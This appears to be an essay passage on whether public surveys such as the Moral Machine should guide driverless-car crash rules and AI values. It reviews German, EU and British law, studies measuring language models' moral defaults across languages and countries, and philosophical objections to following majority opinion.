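In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a long explanation of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic's announcement says the company sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and plans to consult specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology about future versions, but it mentions no public vote or survey. The constitution credits many people inside and outside the company, along with several Claude models. Lawfare questions whether outside reviewers will ever have real authority to amend it.

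Anthropic has continued to ask people what they want. According to its *Societal Impacts* page, nearly 81,000 Claude users took part in a study published in March 2026 on how they use AI, what they hope for and what they fear. They came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The research team says it uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour and improve products. This group was far larger and more international than the thousand Americans consulted in 2023, but it had less control over the result. The Americans voted on particular rules, and anyone could compare their votes with the resulting constitution. The 2026 participants expressed wishes, such as more time with their families, that don't translate directly into rules. The study also included only Claude users, leaving out people whom Claude affects but who don't use it.

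In a description of its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is investing in public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment. The company commits to keep listening to the public but still makes the final decision.

### What people ask for without a list

Both companies asked people to judge statements or responses. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale instead studied what people ask for in their own words. They analysed a few sentences on how an AI should behave, written by each of 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries.

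Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, while most other values were each mentioned by fewer than a quarter of people. Those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted the AI to share unpopular views. People also disagreed about how human an AI should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. Many distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if a user asks. Having people just pick the better of two responses doesn't capture that distinction.

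Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that different people want different things, whereas Anthropic found wide agreement on most statements. These results conflict less than they seem to, because someone who writes 40 words, the average length here, and leaves out fairness may still vote for it when shown a statement about it. A low share of mentions is therefore weak evidence of disagreement. The opposing demands about safeguards and human-like behaviour are much stronger evidence, because some people asked for what others rejected.

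The percentages are also approximate. Two people who sorted the same sample of answers into categories agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If two careful readers often disagree about which values a person asked for, a company that turns such answers into rules will make many of the choices itself.

### Germany's rules and the public's

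Germany relied on experts and lawmakers to decide what a self-driving car may do. As Kirchmair (2023) explains in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the government gave an Ethics Commission the task in July 2016. The commission's 2017 report led to the Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021, the first attempt by any country to regulate self-driving cars comprehensively.

The table compares two of the Commission's rules, and the Act's clause on avoiding accidents, with the Moral Machine's results.

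| Choice | Moral Machine | Ethics Commission, 2017 | German Act, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or animals | People, the strongest preference | Rule 7: accept harm to animals or property to prevent injury to people | Human life has the highest priority |
| More or fewer people | More people | Rule 9: no offsetting of victims, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No explicit rule |
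| Young or old, male or female, fit or unfit | The young, females and the fit | Rule 9: strictly no distinction by personal features | No weighting by personal characteristics |
| Passengers or pedestrians | Pedestrians, a weak preference | Rule 9: those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | No explicit rule |

Rule 7 matches the public's preference for saving people over pets, but this doesn't show that the Commission took the rule from the public. The Moral Machine results came out a year after the Commission's report, and a legal system that protects human dignity would put people above pets whatever a survey found. The match does make the rule easier to defend to citizens.

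Rule 9 seems to conflict with the preference for sparing the young among Moral Machine respondents, but it agrees with what most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose when equal treatment was an option. A German minister could therefore cite a survey to show either that the public opposes the rule or that it supports it. Bigman and Gray asked about the policy itself, so their result is the better guide to whether people would accept Rule 9 as a law. The Moral Machine is probably the better guide to how people would feel after a particular crash in which a car killed a child.

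People also seem to accept distinctions by age in some settings. In the kidney survey, age was the feature that most respondents thought a policy should consider, and American kidney allocation already considers it to some extent. One possible reason is that a kidney may give a younger patient more extra years of life. But saving a younger pedestrian usually preserves more years of life too, so anyone who accepts the use of age in kidney allocation but not in car crashes needs a further reason.

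The German Act turned Rule 9's ban on personal features into law, so survey answers there cannot decide how a car treats most of the features in the Moral Machine. They could still help choose among options the law allows, such as how much weight to give the number of people or a pedestrian's illegal crossing. Rule 9 lists age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, but not breaking the law, which is the only personal consideration that a majority of Bigman and Gray's respondents still wanted a car to take into account.

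### What the German Act leaves open

The Act contains little on how the number of victims should count, and the Commission's wording supports conflicting answers. Suppose a car must hit either one person or three. A programmer who makes it steer towards the one seems to be offsetting victims against one another, but a general program for reducing injuries would steer the same way.

Kirchmair thinks the Act regulates such dilemmas too little to serve as a model for other countries. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, and he argues that this duty gives a prominent place to minimising harm, perhaps even to weighing lives against each other. For the same reason, he wants these choices to be set by law rather than by carmakers or owners, and he objects to a Mercedes representative's statement that its cars would put their occupants first.

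Kirchmair traces part of the confusion to older cases from German criminal law. In 1951 Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car from a full passenger train, killing three workers. Welzel was asking whether a court should punish the official, who had acted in an emergency, but the Commission treated the case as the trolley problem. A court may excuse a person for a choice that a legislature should not require of every car in advance. It may also be right to program cars to make a choice that no individual has a duty to make.

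It is also unclear whether the ban on using personal characteristics allows software to use age to estimate the risk of dying. Suppose a car must hit either a 30-year-old with a 20% chance of dying or an 80-year-old with a 50% chance, because older bodies are more fragile. Software that gives both lives the same weight and minimises expected deaths would hit the 30-year-old. In 1,000 such crashes, about 200 people would die, compared with 350 if the car ignored age and chose at random. A court might allow this because the software uses age as evidence about harm without giving anyone's life a lower value, or the court might read the ban more strictly and forbid it. Under either reading, the car would not follow most Moral Machine visitors' preference for saving the younger person.

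### European and British rules

In the 2020 report *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a group of experts advising the European Commission, chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, doubted that anybody can regulate exactly what a car should do when a crash is unavoidable. The group suggested judging such a crash by how the car distributes risk throughout its driving, and recommended reducing the inequality between well-protected and vulnerable road users. Bonnefon was known for surveys about sacrificing passengers, but this advice fits better with Krügel and Uhl's later finding that people in eight countries largely agree on how a car should manage everyday risk.

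Binding rules use a simpler test. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that still need a driver as a fallback, with the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated ones. Neither regulation defines safety or risk, but both forbid "unreasonable" risk, which they define as a higher overall level of risk to occupants and other road users than a competent and careful human driver would create.

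An overall level does not show who bears the risk. A regulator who looked only at the total could approve either program in Awad and colleagues' cyclist example, even though one of them saves just one of the 20 cyclists whom conventional cars would kill.

The European regulation adds two limits for crashes in which someone's life is at risk whatever the car does. Like the German Act, it forbids weighting people by personal characteristics. It also forbids giving the lives of people outside the vehicle less weight than the lives of those inside. A self-protective vehicle would break this second limit, as would an ethical knob set to fully egoistic. The surveys of American buyers suggest that such a ban could put people off driverless cars, while the South Korean choice experiment suggests that few would care. European lawmakers did not make the ban depend on either finding.

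Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets no rule on age or on the choice between passengers and pedestrians. It requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, and they can decide whether to include such rules there. The statement's aim is that self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and will make the roads safer overall. Ministers must consult organisations that represent businesses, road users and the cause of road safety, so public opinion is one source of information among several. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain, and said it planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

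## Language models compared with and adjusted to each country

A language model will favour some people over others even if the programmer who hands it a decision does not assign a weight to each kind of person. The *model default* is the moral preference that a language model shows without instructions about whose values to follow. Researchers have used the Moral Machine's dilemmas to measure these defaults, and some have tried to move them closer to the answers of people in each country.

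### Putting the dilemmas to a model

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages. The researchers wrote 460 short brake-failure dilemmas in English and translated them with Google Translate. The dataset, MultiTP, covers six of the Moral Machine's nine features: species, number, age, sex, fitness and status. It omits illegal crossing, which most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted a car to consider.

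Language models often refuse to choose between human lives. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, refused 12.1% of the time. Newer models refused much more often, though they refused less when the choice was between people and pets than when it was between men and women. Jin and colleagues therefore wrote the beginning of the answer, up to the words "it should save", and let the model complete the sentence. This is a stricter forced choice than the Moral Machine's. Jin and colleagues treated refusal as an obstacle, but a model that refuses to choose between a man and a woman comes close to the equal treatment that nearly all of Bigman and Gray's respondents preferred.

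The team then measured how far a model was from a country:

1. For each feature, they took the share of dilemmas in which the model saved humans, the larger group, the young, women, the fit or people of high status.
2. They put the country's Moral Machine answers on the same scale, so that an AMCE of 0.49 becomes 0.745.
3. They subtracted one preference vector from the other, squared the six differences, added them up and took the square root.

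The result is 0 if the vectors are identical and √6, or about 2.45, if they are as far apart as possible. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama family, averaged less than 0.6, equivalent to an error of about 25 percentage points on every feature. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini was the furthest from the human answers. It saved humans over pets every time and was nearly as absolute about other features.

### Why a coin toss can score well

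This measure penalises a model for being decisive, even when it sides with the majority. Suppose that in some country 80% of choices spare humans, 75% the larger group, 75% the young, 65% people of high status, 60% the fit and 55% women. A model that always follows the majority is off by 20, 25, 25, 35, 40 and 45 points, which gives a distance of 0.81. A model that tosses a coin is off by 30, 25, 25, 15, 10 and 5 points, which gives a better score of 0.50, even though it would hit the larger group half the time.

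So GPT-4o Mini's last place doesn't show that it disagrees with people about whom to save, though its certainty on some features does depart from public opinion. A model that always saves the woman treats one of the Moral Machine's weakest preferences as a fixed rule. Sex was also the feature most closely related to a model's overall distance from human preferences, with a correlation of 0.87.

### Changing the language of the question

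The same model often answers differently in another language. In MultiTP, the standard deviation across languages ranged from 14.7 to 24.7 depending on the model, apparently in percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to the human answers, was more willing to save animals when asked in Georgian or Filipino, and almost indifferent to fitness in Hungarian or Kazakh. Its English answers resembled its Finnish and Chinese ones, and its German answers resembled its Italian and Ukrainian ones. These groups do not resemble the Moral Machine's clusters of countries, so changing the language seems to change the answers without bringing them closer to what speakers of that language think.

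*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with other moral questions. A 2026 revision covers 13 open models, including versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. In one test, native speakers of six languages supplied the right answers for their own language. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On questions written and judged by Chinese people, the models did best in Russian. The strongest model, Qwen 3.5 27B, most often justified its answers by outcomes in every language except Hindi, where it most often cited duty. These open models are weaker than the leading commercial models of late 2026, so the exact scores may not apply to those.

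Jin and colleagues, by contrast, found no general penalty for less widely spoken languages. Llama 3.1 70B's distance from the human answers was 0.58 in English and only 0.37 in Luxembourgish. A possible explanation is that a model that understands a question poorly may drift towards an even split, like a coin toss, which can reduce its distance from the human answers. Farid and colleagues scored answers as right or wrong, so the same confusion would lower a model's score.

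### A correlation of 0.9

Models look far better in a test based on the World Values Survey. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared 20 models with the survey's results for 55 countries on 19 subjects, such as divorce, bribery and suicide. Claude 3 Opus had the highest correlation with the survey, at 0.90, followed by GPT-4o at 0.89. Even GPT-4o Mini, which came last in MultiTP, reached 0.84.

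Mohammadi and colleagues tested models' knowledge of local norms. They wrote their prompts in English, named the country, and asked the model to recall its norms and rate whether the behaviour was acceptable in that culture. MultiTP instead asks the model what the car should do, and the prompt's language is the only clue to a country. A model can know what most Indonesians think of divorce and still give another answer when the prompt doesn't mention Indonesia.

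The scores also differ. A correlation ignores a constant error, such as rating everything slightly too acceptable, while a distance counts that error on every item. Mohammadi and colleagues calculated one correlation over all 1,045 combinations of country and subject, so a model gets credit for reproducing differences between subjects that are common to most countries. For example, people nearly everywhere condemn terrorism more than drinking alcohol. Suppose that 80% of the variation in the survey lies between subjects and 20% is specific to countries. A model that gave every country the world average for each subject would then have a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, without capturing any differences between countries.

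The 80% is invented, but the example shows that a correlation of 0.9 is weak evidence that a model can tell countries apart. The regional results are more informative. Across all the models, the correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. Claude 3 Opus's correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.82 when the team inferred its views from the probabilities it gave to words such as "right" and "wrong" instead of asking it for a rating.

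### Asking a model to play a person

If a model can roughly predict what people in a country think, a designer could tell it to answer as one of them, but its answers might caricature their views. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 *personas*, short instructions such as "You are a progressive person", and compared the models' answers with those of real people who fit each persona.

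Personas changed the models' answers much more than people's answers differ by the same characteristics, and political personas changed them most. Conservative and progressive visitors to the Moral Machine had answered almost alike. GPT-4o favoured people of high status when it played a conservative and people of low status when it played a progressive, although no group of human respondents had favoured people of low status. Playing a progressive also took GPT-4o further from people than its default was. Its distance from real progressives was 1.16, compared with a distance of 0.85 from respondents in general when it had no persona. These distances cover all nine features, so they aren't comparable with MultiTP's.

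### Four personas for each country

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, try to control this exaggeration by using several personas at once. Their method, DISCA, adjusts a model's answers without retraining it and without using the country's Moral Machine results, which serve only to score the outcome. It works like this:

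1. The team takes a country's World Values Survey answers on ten subjects, including religion, trust and national pride. Software turns the averages into four personas: a young adult, a middle-aged one, an older one and a typical citizen of any age.
2. The model reads each dilemma under every persona and once with no persona. Each time, the software records how strongly the model leans towards one answer.
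3. The software averages the four personas' leanings and blends this average with the leaning the model had without a persona.
4. It searches for a small further correction that no persona strongly opposes. It runs the search twice and shrinks the correction if the results differ, which tends to happen when the personas disagree.
5. After 50 dilemmas, it starts blending in a running average of its earlier decisions for the same country.

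Suppose a model with no persona leans towards saving a child by 2.0, which DISCA's formula converts into a 98% chance of saving the child. The personas lean the same way by 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, an average of 0.6. If this average has a weight of 0.65 and the original leaning has a weight of 0.35, the blend is 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 2.0 = 1.09. A correction of 0.01 raises it to 1.10, or a 90% chance. If the running average is 0.3 and has a weight of 0.6, the final leaning is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1.10 = 0.62, or a 78% chance of saving the child.

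The four personas can be nearly identical. For the United States, their descriptions match on eight of the ten subjects, and the middle-aged persona differs from the typical citizen only in mentioning an age. None of the ten subjects is about crashes.

### What the improvement consists of

Dao-Sy and colleagues tested DISCA on seven open models and 20 countries, using 310 MultiTP dilemmas per country in a local language. DISCA reduced the distance from the human answers by 10% to 24% on six of the models and by 3% on the smallest. The last column of the table shows a much cruder change. The team divided the original model's leanings by eight, which made every answer less confident.

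| Model | Original distance | With DISCA | Less confident only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.849 | 0.668 | 0.720 |
| Magistral Small | 0.403 | 0.350 | 0.363 |
| Phi-4 | 0.454 | 0.346 | 0.381 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.575 | 0.466 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.453 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.638 | 0.571 | 0.520 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.495 | 0.478 | 0.425 |

The crude change, which contains no information about any country, beat DISCA on four of the seven models, though the team knew the human answers when it chose the number eight. Much of what DISCA achieves may therefore come from less decisive answers, which this measure rewards.

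The personas do help. On Phi-4, a paragraph describing the country's average values left the distance practically unchanged at 0.452. Averaging the model's answers under six personas with different social backgrounds, written without any survey data, reduced it to 0.364, most of the way to DISCA's 0.346. The correction that shrinks with disagreement, which gives the paper its title, does not improve the average score, since removing it made the distance slightly smaller on all seven models.

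The running average matters much more, and it is a strange thing to include in a moral decision. It pools all six features and supplies 93% of the final leaning by the last dilemma, so the model's choice between a child and an adult depends mostly on a number it would also use to choose between a person and a cat. The running average also makes the answers depend on the order of the questions.

Two tests cast doubt on whether the method moves a model towards a particular country. When the team gave two Qwen2.5 models the personas of a randomly chosen wrong country, the average distance rose from 0.356 to 0.357 on one model and from 0.395 to 0.412 on the other. The right personas did better in only 11 of the 20 countries on the first model and 12 on the second. Overall, the adjusted answers were also no closer to the human answers of the intended country than to those of a randomly assigned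 one.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose each of the six shares has a standard deviation of three percentage points between countries, which is roughly true of the share sparing the young. The typical distance between two countries is then √(6 × 2 × 0.03²), or about 0.10. DISCA's best average distance is more than three times that. A model this far from every country can improve a great deal by moving towards the world average, whichever country it is supposed to represent. Using the world's average answers everywhere would leave a typical country only about 0.07 away, or 0.15 if the countries varied twice as much. A designer could therefore match these surveys much more closely with that single set of averages than DISCA does with 20 sets of personas.

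A model can also move closer to people's answers overall and still give unacceptable ones. After the adjustment, Llama 3.3 70B still saved the larger group less often than people did in each of the 20 countries, by 45 percentage points on average. Phi-4's distance from Iran's answers rose from 0.397 to 0.530, although its average distance across all countries fell.

Even a model with a perfect score would only reproduce the choices of the Moral Machine's volunteers, including any bias that volunteers in every country share. Dao-Sy and colleagues accept that agreement with a survey doesn't make an answer legitimate, and say DISCA should not drive consequential decisions about individuals.

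### Robots and the order of countries

A shared bias of this kind leaves the order of countries unchanged, so comparing rankings is safer than comparing distances. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, presented in June 2026, uses rankings to study robots that must decide whom to help first. The robot chooses between three residents and one for dementia therapy, between a younger and an older student for a respirator after a laboratory accident, or between a celebrity and an ordinary traveller for rebooking a ticket. GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite made 57,600 of these decisions in the languages of the United States, China, Japan and Mexico.

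The audit tested whether, for example, a model favoured the larger group more often in countries where the Moral Machine had found a stronger preference for saving more people. Its measure is +1 if the models rank the countries in the same order as the survey, −1 if they reverse the order, and 0 if matches and reversals cancel out. The overall score was +0.086, and Mistral Large scored highest at +0.315. In about half of the tests, a model made the same choice 100 times out of 100, which leaves little room for differences between countries.

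Telling a model which country it was serving made no difference, and also asking it to reason step by step lowered the result to −0.079. The best result, +0.319, came from prompts that added a description of whom people in that country tend to put first. But the researchers based those descriptions on the same Moral Machine rankings they used to score the answers. Even with these descriptions, the models got worse at tracking the countries' preferences about helping many people or few.

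The researchers warn of a *portability trap*, Selbst and colleagues' term for the mistake of moving a tool into a social setting where it may not fit. They assume that countries would rank in the same order when the question changes from whom to spare in a crash to whom to help first, which they concede they can't verify. Japan ranked last for saving the larger group in a crash, but that doesn't show that Japanese families would be unusually willing to let three dementia patients wait while a robot comforts one.

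The low score could therefore mean that the models do not reflect national preferences or that the crash rankings are the wrong standard for a care home. DISCA's mixed results outside crash dilemmas are another reason for caution. It raised accuracy by about two percentage points on questions about social norms in 17 countries, but simpler methods did better on two other tests of cultural values. A company that wants a robot to reflect local priorities would do better to ask local people about the robot's actual tasks.

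## Whether surveyed judgements should guide the machine

Bringing a machine's choices closer to survey results is progress only if the survey is a good guide to what the machine should do. Awad and colleagues seem ambivalent about this. They write that the public's preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy", but they also welcome the chance to decide as a community what is right and make machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

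In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the bioethicist John Harris gives the Moral Machine researchers' claims their most ambitious reading. He accuses the researchers of presuming that citizens' agreement gives carmakers a moral licence to spare some people and condemn others, and says this licence would cover killing people outside the car to save the car and its occupants. That last charge is odd, since the survey's respondents slightly preferred to spare pedestrians.

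### Four arguments for following the public

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People should have a say in rules that could kill them. Crash software imposes such a rule on everybody who uses the roads. | The public's answers should set the rule. |
| Acceptance | Driverless cars will save lives if people adopt them. People won't adopt cars whose rule they reject. | The rule should match what the public thinks is right. |
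| Collective accuracy | Each person is more likely than not to judge a dilemma correctly. People make their mistakes independently, so the mistakes tend to cancel out. | The majority's answer is probably correct. |
| Expert disagreement | Cars need a rule before the experts will agree on one. Society's view is the best available stand-in. | The rule should follow society's view. |

The premises about legitimacy are hard to deny, but people can have a say in a rule without a survey setting it. Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane make this point in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. In a democracy, a law that lacks public support can still be legitimate if the public took part in making it, for instance by electing the legislators. Public support for a policy is a reason to adopt it, but other reasons can outweigh it.

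The Moral Machine was also a poor way to give people a say, because its visitors were playing a game and most of the people a crash rule could kill never took part. Even a proper referendum would have limits. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu argue in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendums often produce coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's preferences.

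Harris goes further, calling it "outrageous in the extreme" that mere preferences might decide who is spared and who is condemned, in a passage that Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane quote. But speed limits also affect who dies, and few people think voters should have no influence on them. His complaint is much stronger against rule by opinion poll, which gives the losing side no chance to debate or appeal, than against public influence in general.

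The acceptance argument is about which rules people will tolerate, which may include many they wouldn't have chosen. If a government is considering ten rules and the public would refuse to ride in cars that followed three of them, the argument rules out only those three. The argument could also support an immoral rule. If enough people refused to ride in cars that gave ethnic minorities equal protection, a racist rule might save the most lives, and the argument would then support it. Keeling accepts that a rule needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, because we have a moral reason to reject an immoral rule even if society endorses it.

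Governments can also change what people accept. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane suggest that if people are reluctant to buy the more ethical car, a government could offer them incentives or even coerce them. So even when a survey predicts resistance, the government still has to decide whether to give way to it. Huang, who studies how laws affect moral intuitions, says that people's intuitions may affect whether they approve of a law, but does not presuppose that lawmakers should derive norms from surveys.

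Etienne (2020), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, disputes the premise that driverless cars will save lives. According to a summary by Rigley (2022), Etienne argues that the cars would save different people rather than more people, and appeals to the philosopher Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem*. The appeal fails because Parfit's problem arises when a choice determines who will ever exist, and the people on the road already exist. If ten of them die instead of 100, 90 more survive, whoever they are.

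### When a crowd is wiser than its members

The mathematics behind collective accuracy goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the 18th century. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering correctly, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. With millions of people, it would be right almost every time. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time, and adding people makes the majority even less likely to be right.

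The independence of people's judgements matters just as much. Suppose that people have a 60% chance of being right on seven dilemmas in ten, but a common prejudice or a misleading picture reduces this to 40% on the other three. One person will be right 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time. The majority in a huge crowd will get nearly all of the seven right and nearly all of the three wrong, so it will be right about 70% of the time, and adding more respondents will not improve on that.

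Moral surveys are likely to contain shared mistakes. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane count agreement across cultures in favour of an intuition, unless someone has shown the intuition to be biased. But they point out that nearly everyone once held some views we now regard as prejudice, such as the belief that women should be subordinate. The change in wording that shifted Bigman and Gray's results would have shifted them in the same direction with a million respondents.

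### When the experts disagree

Experts disagree. In the basic trolley case, utilitarians think we must divert the trolley from five people towards one, and some duty-based philosophers think we must not. Strict egalitarians should presumably toss a coin, which gives all six people a 50% chance of survival. Lawlor (2022) argues in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that even people who would divert the trolley should not want a car to swerve if swerving puts others at risk.

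Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane add that ethical theories themselves depend on intuitions, and that philosophers' intuitions also change with the framing of a case. Ignoring the public could therefore replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Policymakers could also pick experts who already agree with them.

Disagreement among experts is a good reason not to leave everything to philosophers, but it gives the public's view weight only on the questions that divide them. Kantians, utilitarians and contractualists can all reject a rule that favours women over men, so expert disagreement is no reason to consult the public about that rule. Even where experts disagree, it doesn't follow that the public knows better. Their disagreement might instead be a reason to hold a lottery or to leave the decision to a legislature.

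### Whether a majority can be evidence of what is right

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to scoring machines against the public's answers. We can score an image classifier because its test photographs are labelled with what they show. Researchers who score a car's software against the Moral Machine use the majority's answer as the label, so they measure agreement with the majority rather than whether the software's choices are right. The distances between language models and countries can be misread in the same way.

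LaCroix also thinks such researchers misunderstand what dilemmas are for. When philosophers explain why people's intuitions differ between cases, they conclude that if people have roughly these intuitions, a particular principle explains them. That conclusion doesn't tell anyone what to do. On this view, dilemmas are designed to have no right answer, so they can't be used to test whether a machine chooses correctly.

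Someone who denies that moral facts exist could reply that social acceptability is then the best thing to measure. LaCroix grants this but says it misses the point, because researchers often think they are measuring ethics when they are measuring opinion. A company might then advertise a car as "ethical" because it did well on a set of trolley problems.

That warning seems right, but the claim that dilemmas have no right answer is too strong. A hard question can still have an answer, and most people don't find it hard to choose between hitting a person and hitting a pet. LaCroix concedes in a footnote that if we knew utilitarianism to be correct, we could use dilemmas to test a machine. So the problem is that we don't agree on the right answers, which leaves open whether the public's judgements are some evidence of what they are.

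Whether surveyed judgements should guide the machine depends on whether moral intuitions are evidence. LaCroix doubts that intuitions establish much, even in the philosophy of knowledge, where a famous set of thought experiments "says more about philosophers than it does about knowledge". This doubt applies as much to experts who build theories on their own intuitions as it does to the public. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane assume, as they say most moral philosophers do, that an intuition can justify a moral view unless prejudice or bias turns out to have produced it. On that assumption, a survey can count as moral evidence, though stronger reasons can outweigh it.

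Neither view justifies inferring "the car should do this" directly from "most people prefer this". But the legitimacy and acceptance arguments don't depend on that inference. They rest on claims about who should have a say and what will save lives, so refuting them means disputing those claims.

### Prejudice in the answers

Some of the survey's answers appear to express prejudice, most clearly the preference for people of high status. It is wrong to build prejudice into a machine that decides who gets hurt. If both claims are true, a designer cannot simply adopt the public's answers.

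Jaques (2019) argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that the survey's status categories have no moral content. They rank a businessperson above somebody with no stated job, who might be a teacher, and put a person convicted of using marijuana in the same class as a mass murderer. Many homeless people are military veterans, and Larry Nassar, who molested hundreds of young gymnasts, was a doctor.

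Jaques adds that nobody could calculate a person's social value. A kind young doctor might save the life of a man who goes on to become another Hitler. A car also couldn't infer social value from appearance, since some cancer researchers dress like homeless people and some serial killers wear expensive suits. Status therefore doesn't work as a criterion, even for someone who thinks that more useful people should get priority.

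Awad and colleagues are also cautious, noting that judgements based on sex and status vary considerably between countries and seem to reflect how egalitarian each society is. The preference for executives therefore looks more like a symptom of inequality than a considered view about whom to save.

The Moral Machine did not test preferences about ethnicity, religion or nationality. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane cite smaller studies in which many people favoured compatriots over foreigners and some discriminated by race or social class. They think the public very probably has such preferences and that policymakers should ignore them, however strong they are. By leaving these features out, the survey's designers excluded some of the preferences that would have been hardest to defend, so moral judgement had shaped the data before the public answered.

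The objection doesn't discredit every answer. A preference for saving five people over one treats each of them as equally important, and it would be strange to reject that preference because the same respondents also favoured executives. But separating the acceptable answers from the prejudiced ones requires a standard that the survey doesn't provide.

### Answers without debate or responsibility

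Etienne objects that people answering a survey don't reason with each other. Rigley quotes him as writing, "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". Visitors to the Moral Machine gave their first reactions, whereas people who take a moral question seriously argue about it and may change their minds.

This is a fair criticism of the website, but a government could fix much of the problem by giving people information and time to debate. Feffer and colleagues call for deliberation that gives disadvantaged communities an effective voice, rather than averaging alone. Awad and colleagues themselves hope their work will encourage governments to hold inclusive public consultations.

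Deliberation can, however, weaken the argument from collective accuracy. People who talk to each other can correct each other's mistakes, but they can also copy them, and then the mistakes are no longer independent. A government therefore has good reason to bring people together if it wants legitimacy, but some reason to keep them apart if it only wants their errors to cancel out.

Respondents also bear no responsibility for the outcome. Someone who clicks to let an elderly man die never has to face his family. Awad and colleagues admit that preferences may change once cars start killing identifiable people. Etienne worries that the chain of responsibility breaks if the car makes the decision, because a car is not a moral agent.

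A legislature can preserve accountability by enacting the rule and taking responsibility for it. If survey results alone determined the rule, officials could blame the survey, which is a good reason to avoid that approach. Etienne would instead leave ethical decisions to human drivers, but this doesn't work for a car without a driver.

### Whether crash dilemmas are the right cases to ask about

In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a driverless car could ever face a real crash dilemma. According to Keeling, Himmelreich reasons that a slow car can avoid the dilemma, while a fast one is unlikely to have enough control to choose a victim. Awad and colleagues reply that we need to agree on a rule beforehand however rare these cases are, but this reply works only if the cases are possible.

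Keeling's own reply would work even if the artificial cases never happened. Ideal gases, whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy, don't exist, but we can still learn a lot about real gases from the ideal gas law. In the same way, an artificial case can isolate one moral consideration that also matters in messier situations.

Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. If a nearby car brakes, the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians, but the car can save them by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If so, minimising deaths can't be all that matters, and the difference between killing people and letting them die may matter too. The model that Noothigattu and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine data has no weight for that difference, so if its weights favoured saving more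 people, it would choose to hit the motorcyclist.

One weakness of the comparison with gases is that scientists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, but nobody has a comparable measurement for morality. The best evidence is indirect. In Krügel and Uhl's experiments with Americans, replacing certain death with a small risk barely changed participants' answers.

Nyholm and Smids think that risk makes real crashes a different kind of moral problem from dilemmas with certain outcomes. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* also stresses that a car makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, so slowing down earlier may prevent the dilemma. Keeling answers that a car that weighs risks still needs a measure of how bad each outcome would be, and that dilemmas with certain outcomes can help to settle this.

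Surveyed judgements cannot settle everything, because some moral concerns are about each person's chance of being harmed. Suppose a car must hit one of two similar people. Someone who counts only deaths will be indifferent between always hitting the person on the left and choosing at random, but someone who thinks each person deserves an equal chance will want the random choice. The Moral Machine did not offer this option, so it did not measure how many people want it.

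Some designers want to feed dilemmas into a crash algorithm and have it return the permitted manoeuvres. Keeling concedes that there is a decisive objection to this, because the car won't have exact information about how many people are involved or how likely each is to survive, and because driving software generally learns from examples instead of following explicit moral rules. Dilemmas can still help engineers and philosophers work out what matters when they design the car, but this defence of dilemmas doesn't support using averaged survey answers to steer the car in the last second before impact.

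### An algorithm is a policy

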